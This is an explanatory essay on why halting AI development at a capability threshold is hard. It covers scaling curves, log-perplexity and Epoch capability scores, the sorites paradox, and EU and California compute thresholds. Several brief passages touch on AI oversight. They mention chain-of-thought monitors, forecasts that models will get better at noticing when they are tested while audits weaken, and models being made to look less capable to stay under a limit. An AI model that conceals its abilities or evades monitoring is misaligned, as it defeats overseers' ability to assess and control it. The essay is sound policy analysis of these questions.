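# Why It Is Hard to Halt AI Development at a Capability Threshold

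## What does it mean to halt AI at a capability threshold, and why is it said to be hard?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which development must stop or meet extra conditions. Halting AI at a threshold means letting developers build systems up to that level but forbidding anything more capable, either for a fixed time or until they meet the conditions, such as showing that they can control the next system. Proposed thresholds range from the level of the best chatbot of early 2023 to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Every proposal faces the same long-standing objection that AI improves gradually, a great many people can improve it, and nearly all of them have good reasons to continue.

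### How a frontier model is made

A halt would mainly affect frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Making one takes chips, data and algorithms. The chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time, and developers link many thousands of them in data centres. The data are largely text and computer code, much of it from the internet. The algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, lets a developer reach the same ability with less computation.

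At the start, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Training then makes quintillions or more of small adjustments to the parameters, each meant to improve the network's performance on vast data sets, according to a statement for the US Senate by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program compares the prediction with the real text, works out which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all, and repeats. The average error, called log-perplexity, falls as training continues. The abilities to translate and to program appear during this process without anyone writing them in, and the developer finds out what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

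After pretraining, developers train the network further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. They also give it mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check, and reinforce whatever led to a correct solution. This can make an existing network considerably more capable.

A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), at about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference, which is running a model after training, takes only about 2 × N operations per token, or 200 billion in this example. The developer could therefore generate about 30 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute as the training run. Under a ban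 on training, people could still run finished models, and those models might even do somewhat better than before, since a model that reasons at length about a hard problem often solves more with the same parameters.

### Stopping, slowing and confining

People who talk of stopping AI can mean different things. A halt now needs no threshold, because the current frontier is the limit. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took this view in 2023, when he called for an indefinite pause. A halt at a threshold lets work continue until systems reach a stated level. Russell proposed a conditional version on a World Economic Forum podcast, where he said that companies should not be building general-purpose AI as intelligent as humans unless they already have a way to keep control of it.

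Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. People have proposed several ways to do this, such as capping how much training compute may grow each year. Confinement means running a finished system with little or no access to the outside world, which a company can do to its own system without anyone else's cooperation. A halt, however, is hard mostly because it depends on what everyone else builds.

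### The argument

Put as premises, the case that a halt is hard runs like this:

1. Intelligence comes in degrees. Systems improve by small steps, so no level of ability is the obvious place to stop.
2. Progress needs few resources, and many actors can make it.
3. The same advances are useful and dangerous, so each actor gains by taking the next step.

A halt will therefore last only if nearly everyone who could continue development stops and can check that the others have stopped too.

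Each premise rules out an easier sort of halt. If AI development had a line as conspicuous as a nuclear test, governments could agree on it without much haggling. If only two or three parties could continue development, they would need to monitor only one another. And if developers gained nothing from the next step, there would be little to monitor. The technical term for the situation in premise 3 is dual use, meaning that one technology serves both beneficial and harmful, or civilian and military, purposes.

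The conclusion covers only what a halt requires and leaves open whether anyone can meet that requirement, so two people can accept all three premises and still disagree about whether to attempt one. Someone who concludes that a halt should not be tried must also assume that near-universal restraint is out of reach and that a partial halt would just hand the lead to whoever is least careful. Someone who concludes that only an international agreement will do must instead assume that states could reach and police one, and must also judge that the danger is worth the trouble.

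The premises can also be partly true. If advancing the frontier takes enormous resources but following a few steps behind takes modest ones, a halt among the leaders might hold for some time and then fail, rather than never starting at all.

### Where it came from

Most of the argument already appears in Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a Wired magazine article that predates today's AI models. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was writing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He wrote that in each field "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" adds up to great power and great danger. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he argued that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, which put them within reach of small groups. These technologies also divided less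 neatly into commercial and military uses than nuclear technology had.

That is close to all three premises, although Joy's point about small advances concerns how danger builds up, and he does not ask where in the sequence one could stop. He also thought the last breakthrough might come suddenly, which fits badly with smooth progress. In the article, Joy takes his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who replies that the changes will come gradually and that people will get used to them. Hillis seems to have found this reassuring, but it makes stopping harder, since nothing in particular prompts people who have got used to each step to refuse the next one.

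Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He expected verification, or checking that parties to an agreement comply, to be difficult but possible. It would require something like the regime for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, and scientists willing to swear an oath and blow the whistle. He added that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. If premise 3 is right, that would make a halt on AI very hard to verify.

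*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared at Extropy.org within weeks, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. A decade later, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made the fullest early case for that view in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that international institutions could not verify a ban even on nuclear weapons, which require relatively few technologies and a great deal of infrastructure. Strong AI, by contrast, has many possible routes, and research on it "can be done in a garage". He also considered Joy's oath hopeless. Many scientists would not share Joy's forecasts, governments would not let them keep such a promise, and industry would pay them handsomely to break it. Even scientists willing to keep it would struggle to do so, because nobody can predict which discoveries will drive AI forward in the long run. This last objection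 is the nearest McGinnis comes to premise 1, though he does not argue from the continuity of intelligence.

Joy and McGinnis both think that the work needs little equipment, that it has both good and harmful uses, and that one country's restraint would not be enough. McGinnis grants that a global agreement is the only realistic alternative to giving up the technology unilaterally. But he calls verifying one "a nonstarter", and warns that if the United States abstained, rogue states would have even more reason to continue. He wanted the government to use peer-reviewed grants to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. He also thought the fear of uncontrollable machines overblown, which made it easier for him than for Joy to give up on a halt. Frontier training now takes place in very large data centres rather than garages, and how far this weakens premise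 2 is one of the main points in dispute.

The sources for Premise 1 are more scattered. By 2015, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others were arguing that no clear line divides narrow AI from general AI, and that governments were unlikely to restrict something so hard to define and so profitable because of speculative risks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that may not pause, or even slow down, at "Humanville Station". He meant that human-level intelligence is a milestone only from a human perspective. He quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design machines better than itself.

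Bostrom's argument is about what happens after machines reach human level, and it applies whether they get there gradually or in a jump, so it would be a mistake to cite him in support of smooth progress. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Miles Brundage was already complaining that its ideas were often mischaracterized.

Russell states Premise 3 most plainly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*. Critics had accused people who warn about AI of forgetting its benefits. Russell answered that without the benefits there would be no reason to do AI research, and so no danger to discuss. In the article, he proposes a technical remedy, replacing machines that pursue a fixed objective with something better founded. In a later interview with The Trajectory, *Avoiding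 the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, he called for red lines that governments can enforce. He compared the race between developers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The first prominent attempt to name a threshold was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter was dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During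 the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to oversee. More than 31,000 people signed, including Russell.

The letter combines several ideas that should be kept separate. Its threshold was the best publicly known model at the time, so it called for an immediate halt as well as a halt at a threshold. It also endorsed limiting the pace of development, quoting OpenAI's remark that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the compute they use. Its demand for a verifiable pause that includes all key actors is very close to the conclusion of the argument above. But the letter listed the tools for verification, such as tracking large pools of computing power, among the things for developers and policymakers to build in parallel with the pause, even though the pause would have needed them from its first day.

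No pause followed. A year later, the institute noted that companies were investing vast sums in ever larger training runs. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The letter did help bring AI risk to governments' attention, which may have been the more realistic goal.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the signatories had missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, but he had a point about the wording. "Powerful" has no unit of measurement, and a new model might be better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at translation. The institute soon suggested training compute as a measurable stand-in, but OpenAI had published no figure for GPT-4, so other labs could not know where the line lay. A lab with better algorithms might also surpass GPT-4's abilities while using less compute. Labs would also have had to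 judge a model's power before training it, when the only sure way to learn what a model can do is to train it and test it. It was not clear whether GPT-4 itself, after another round of training, would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

The pause would also have affected companies unequally. As worded, it would have held OpenAI at GPT-4's level while letting its rivals train models up to that level, so OpenAI, as the leader, had the most to lose by agreeing.

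In 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much higher threshold. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Applying that rule doesn't require comparing a new model with GPT-4, but someone still has to decide which model short of superintelligence is the last one developers may build. Developers may well reach that model by a series of steps that each look much like the one before.

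## Is machine intelligence a continuous quantity with no natural stopping point?

Premise 1 tends to conflate three claims. The mildest is that a model's inputs and its error in predicting text change by small amounts. A stronger claim is that particular abilities, such as adding long numbers or breaking into a computer, also arrive gradually. The strongest is that danger, too, rises gradually. Someone can accept the mildest claim and reject the other two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to this position in an essay with some of the best recent data on the question.

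### The error curve

The error in question is log-perplexity. At each place in a text that it has not seen before, the network gives every possible next token a probability. Write p₁ for the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ for the second, and so on up to the last token, number T. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score 0. Reversing the logarithm converts a score into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) the model gave the right token, so a score of 0.91 means e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

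*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a very regular curve as developers add compute. In the paper's fits, the error varied roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. The curve has no step or kink where a developer might naturally stop.

OpenAI published Pachocki's essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026. It gives log-perplexity scores for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and links some of the scores to what the models could do.

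| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki links with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Further abilities, nature unknown |

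The percentages assume natural logarithms, the usual convention for training error. With base 2, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would correspond to a rise from 53% to 59% instead of 40% to 47%. The improvement looks modest either way, and the test text was code from OpenAI's own codebase. Yet OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. At about 0.76, the Free Press Journal recounts, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

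The scores also improved less smoothly over time than the scaling curve might suggest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they barely differ between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, then improve quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way the scores were measured partly explains this pattern. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it concedes that the test set is small. But if the pattern is real, scores can improve smoothly with compute and still barely change for nearly three years before improving quickly.

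### Why nobody could read the abilities off the curve

Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky put it more strongly, saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

Part of the reason is that log-perplexity is an average over a great many tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in some hard reasoning, and a model's probability of getting such tokens right rises from 1% to 50%. That could turn a useless mathematician into a good one, but it would lower the average by only about 0.004, which is hard to see on a graph that runs from 0.99 to 0.76. Getting slightly better at predicting variable names in code could lower the average by the same amount.

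People were making this complaint long before the essay. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, an online discussion about forecasting AI, one participant objected that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of test sentences. People were impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

A second reason is that many tasks have several steps, all of which must go right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a ten-step task with probability p¹⁰. At 80% per step it succeeds about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks will see mostly failure and then fairly sudden success.

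This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani et al., 2022) defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On short arithmetic problems, for instance, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply.

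Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from how answers were scored. More than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large public set of tasks, involved one of two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for answers with some digits right, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became steady improvement.

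The evidence that AI abilities improve smoothly is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by their prediction error instead of their size. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell below a certain value and then began to rise, even under scoring rules that give partial credit. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it cautions that other abilities remained hard to predict.

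Some abilities arrive gradually if one measures them finely enough, and researchers can forecast a few of them. But it helps to know in advance which ability to measure, and nobody had a partial-credit test for proving theorems that no human had proved. Partial credit is also the wrong standard for many dangers. If breaking into a power company's network takes ten steps, a model that gets eight right still fails, and the next model can succeed by getting just two more right.

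### Pachocki's proposed limit

Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He wants an industry standard that sets the first limit and its milestone, and eventually a framework for successive limits, the Hindustan Times reports. His proposal amounts to a halt at a capability threshold. However, PYMNTS points out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that he suggested no number for the first limit and no date.

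Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also called for limits on superintelligence, and Altman hopes the field will agree to common limits. The Vanguard USA found no sign in the essay, or in early coverage of it, that another developer had agreed to them. Microsoft did publish a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, which is at least a first step toward transparency.

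Microsoft could make that comparison only because OpenAI let it use the same test text and because both companies split text into tokens the same way. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 1 in 8. If one treats the word as a single token, its average error per token is ln 8, or 2.08. If the other splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average error per token is 0.69. The second model appears three times better, though both predict the word equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total error by the number of bytes of text instead, which would remove this problem. Labs would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

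A more serious weakness is that log-perplexity reflects only pretraining. Pachocki himself says that letting a model reason before it answers makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads the flat stretch of the graph as evidence that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later training and from reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. If governments had banned any model even slightly better than GPT-4 on this measure in 2023, OpenAI might still have been able to release much of what it released over the next two and a half years.

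*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. Imagine ten questions with two possible answers each. One model assigns the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so the answer it rates most likely is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another assigns the right answer 95% on nine questions and 10% on the last. It gets one question wrong, but its log-perplexity is only 0.28 because it assigns such high probabilities to the right answers on the other nine.

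Some of any text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach a score of 0, and nobody knows how low the floor is. If the floor for OpenAI's test code were 0.5, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same move would remove more than half. *Explained*, Mint's guide to the proposal, reports that Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability. Equal improvements in score may therefore bring very unequal gains in ability, and the gains may become more unequal at the low scores where a limit would matter most.

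### A second scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes the opposite approach and measures finished models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains in its original form, puts models and benchmarks on a single scale by a method borrowed from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In essence, the method assumes that

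expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A program finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The scale has no maximum, and a score means nothing except in comparison with other scores.

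GPT-4 scores 126 points on this index and GPT-5.2 scores 153, though their log-perplexities barely differ. Epoch AI found that the best score rose linearly by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. By late 2026 the record was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

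The straight line is weaker evidence for gradual progress than it seems, because it bends where reasoning models arrived and because how gradual it looks depends on the units. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that an AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. If that still holds, 14 points a year means tasks about seven times as long every year. Under the index's formula, steady progress also produces quick change on any one benchmark. With a = 0.3, a model 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty would score about 5%, and a model 10 points above it would score about 95%. At 14 points a year, the frontier would cover that range in less than a year and a half.

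A limit based on the index would avoid the main fault of one based on log-perplexity, because the index reflects what reasoning and later training add. But a developer can know a model's score only after building it, which is one reason lawmakers have mostly preferred to count training compute. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and one who wanted to stay under a limit would presumably make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, so a limit could miss a model that is very good at hacking.

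### Is there anything there to measure?

Both scales assume that there is something general to measure. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, the writer Mike Brock (2026) argues that nobody has justified this assumption. He uses a test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who held that it must be possible to add amounts of a true quantity, as with lengths, and not only to rank them. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. An IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70, because the score only places a person relative to a reference group. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

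*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a related argument against the Epoch index, whose intervals depend on modelling assumptions. An equal gain on the index isn't necessarily an equal gain in capability, just as moving from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in cleverness as moving from 85 to 100.

Brock seems right about the units, but a legal limit doesn't need them. A shop could refuse to stock any mineral that scratches quartz without knowing how much harder than quartz it is. A limit requires only an order, meaning that people can agree which of any two models is more advanced. A more serious objection is that no such order exists, because models have different strengths and it makes no sense to ask which is ahead overall. AI abilities have not arrived in the order people acquire them, and models that could write decent sonnets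 still failed to count the letters in a word.

The evidence suggests that AI models can be roughly ranked by overall ability. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found that models that do well on one usually do well on the rest. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and programming. Some of this correlation is expected, since newer models tend to outperform much older ones on almost everything, and Epoch AI cautions that many of the correlations are based on only a handful of models.

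The reason these abilities go together matters for a halt. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes two possibilities. The pattern may be deep, with one underlying ability behind all the scores, or contingent, because developers happen to work on everything at once. The paper also reports a smaller pattern that sets Anthropic's Claude models apart, apparently because of how Anthropic trains them, which counts somewhat in favour of contingency. If the pattern is deep, a limit on general ability would hold back dangerous abilities along with nearly everything else. If it is contingent, developers might be able to leave out the dangerous abilities and continue with the rest, but someone could also build a specialised model with dangerous abilities that stays below a general limit.

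### Thresholds that nobody can see

Some people who accept that AI progress is continuous still expect a sharp change in its effects. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), takes this view, using nuclear fission as its main analogy. Each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions, and the outcome depends on the average number of new fissions that each one causes. Adding uranium raises this number smoothly, and nothing special happens to any single neutron as the number passes 1. Yet after a thousand generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size if the number is 0.99, and grows about twenty-thousandfold if it is 1.01.

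Yudkowsky and Soares also point to human brains, which are three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees but otherwise look much the same. Our ancestors' brains grew by small steps, and at some point that was enough for language, science and eventually trips to the moon. They do not claim to know which step mattered, or how far today's AI is from a similar one. AI models have already grown much more than fourfold. By the supplement's figures, they grew about a thousandfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. So size alone does not seem to be the trigger. The analogy shows that hidden thresholds are possible but gives little idea of how likely one is.

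If they are right, premise 1 is false as stated, because there is a natural stopping point just below the threshold. But it would be hard to stop there, because AI developers have no measurement they can use to predict when they will reach the threshold. Enrico Fermi's team had one when they built the first nuclear reactor in 1942. They counted neutrons after adding each layer and worked out in advance at which layer the reaction would sustain itself.

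The most popular candidate for a natural stopping point is the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research, which would set off the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. That is ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. At 100%, people no longer set the pace, and the limit is how fast the available chips can run experiments.

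Full automation is therefore a real milestone but a poor place to halt, because most of the acceleration that people fear could come before it. Automation is also well under way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By that count, AI does about three-quarters of the work, although a day of machine work may not be worth a day of a researcher's. Agreeing when AI's share of the work has reached 90% would be at least as hard as agreeing what counts as more powerful than GPT-4. Pachocki thinks that a measure based on perplexity would avoid this problem, because it depends on the resulting models, however much of their development AI has taken over.

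### Heaps and speed limits

Suppose AI has no hidden threshold and everything about it changes by degrees. The argument that nobody can therefore draw a line is a version of the sorites paradox, usually credited to the ancient Greek philosopher Eubulides. In the paradox, ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after enough steps a single grain is a heap.

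A sorites argument for continuing AI development assumes that a model with a log-perplexity of 0.91 is safe enough to build, and that if a model is safe enough, so is one that scores 0.001 lower. Repeating the second step 230 times leads to the conclusion that a model at 0.68 is safe enough, and repeating it further leads to the same conclusion about any model that anyone could build. The same reasoning can also start from a model that is plainly too dangerous and conclude that a chatbot from 2022 is too dangerous, so it can't be a good reason for continuing or for stopping.

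Most philosophers reject the step as well as the conclusion, but they disagree about what has gone wrong. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, and that we cannot know it. Others say that each step is very nearly true, and that the small shortfalls add up. On this second view, if every step from 0.91 to 0.68 added a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, no single step would seem worth opposing, but together they would add 23 points.

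*The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, is even closer to the case of AI because it includes the benefits of each step. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, an increase he cannot feel, in return for $10,000, but he can never turn it down again. Every step looks like a good bargain, yet he ends up rich and in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to go back to the start. Quinn advises choosing a reasonable stopping point beforehand and keeping to it, even though one more step will still look like a good bargain then. The puzzle illustrates how premises 1 and 3 work together, and it is also an argument for agreeing on a threshold early.

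The law often draws lines on continuous quantities. A car at 31 miles per hour has about 7% more kinetic energy than one at 30, and driving doesn't become reckless between those speeds. People don't suddenly gain good judgement when they turn 18, and Britain set the age of majority at 21 until 1970. Such lines are arbitrary within a range, but people accept them because a line in about the right place is better than none. Continuity even helps a little, since a developer whose model improves smoothly in training can stop just short of a limit. But vagueness makes it harder to agree on the limit. If a capability score of 0.72 is no better justified as a limit than 0.71, a company whose next model is expected to score 0.71 has an obvious reason to haggle, and so does every company after it.

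A precise threshold can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted artificial general intelligence as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. An accountant could apply that test, but as Brock says, a firm can earn that much from a product that nobody would call a mind.

Governments set speed limits after decades of crashes, with a good idea of how many people die at each speed, and a driver who goes slightly over the limit usually gets home. A limit on AI would lack these advantages, because nobody has yet built models at the capability levels in question. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested, and current auditing methods to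 become less effective. The level at which a model becomes dangerous therefore depends on how well people can monitor it as well as on what it can do, and that level may change while they are trying to find it.

The usual precaution against a dangerous threshold in an unknown place is to stop well short of it, but it is hard to choose a margin without some idea of where the threshold might be. People who expect a hidden threshold will want a wide margin, perhaps so wide that today's models are already inside it. Those who expect gradual change will see such a margin as years of lost progress in medicine and mathematics. There are no accident statistics to settle the disagreement.

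## What could a legal limit measure?

Governments have to define a legal limit in terms of something people can measure. California's AI safety law, SB 53, already lists some qualities to look for. It requires a yearly review of how the state defines a frontier model, and the reviewers must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). A halt also needs a measure that closely tracks danger, and none of the main candidates does well on all four criteria.

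| Basis for the limit | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Yes, with access to records or chips | Loosely |
| Tested abilities | Only as a forecast | Only if the developer cooperates | Better, for dangers that someone thought to test |
| Prohibited behaviours and uses | No | Often only after the event | Closely, if the definition is right |
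| Autonomy, generality and intelligence combined | Partly, from the design | With difficulty | Fairly closely |

### Training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's design and uses the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

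6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Austria's regulator arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the total is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16% above the other estimate. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. An inspector could therefore get nearly the same answer from the data centre alone as from the design alone, so a developer would find it hard to hide a large run by misreporting only one of them.

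The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, but many newer models use only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 18 times too high. *Training compute thresholds*, a study of the EU's rules, lists such architectures among the difficulties of estimating training compute and calls for standard methods.

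Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, which can be before training begins. The developer may sell the model, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

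SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later training as well as pretraining. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Neither law bans training above its threshold.

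Both laws were in force in late 2026. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that a July amendment postponed many of the AI Act's other rules but left the duties for these models on schedule. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has so far stayed in force despite an executive order by President Trump that discourages state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the order as a threat to SB 53. New York will apply the same 10²⁶ threshold from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois will start enforcing a similar law at about the same time, one that also requires independent audits.

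Compute does well on timing and checking, since a developer has to book the chips before using them, but it is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published, with less than a tenth of the compute, and by this estimate it falls well below the EU's threshold. Conversely, a weather-forecasting model might take an enormous amount of compute and threaten nobody, which is why the Commission exempts models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. SB 53's drafters acknowledged that numerical thresholds were an imperfect starting point, according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

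The counting rules leave gaps too. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's output. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model, which it keeps in-house, and another 6 × 10²⁴ to generate output from it and train a small model on that output. The Commission counts only the 6 × 10²⁴ towards the small model's total, so the small model stays under the threshold even though it may have learnt much of what the large one can do.

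The AI Act has ways to correct such mistakes. The Commission can designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. But both decisions compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time, whose abilities the Commission expects to improve. That standard suits a law for monitoring the leading models, but it wouldn't work for a halt, because the limit would rise whenever someone released a better model.

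The 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Bertuzzi also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

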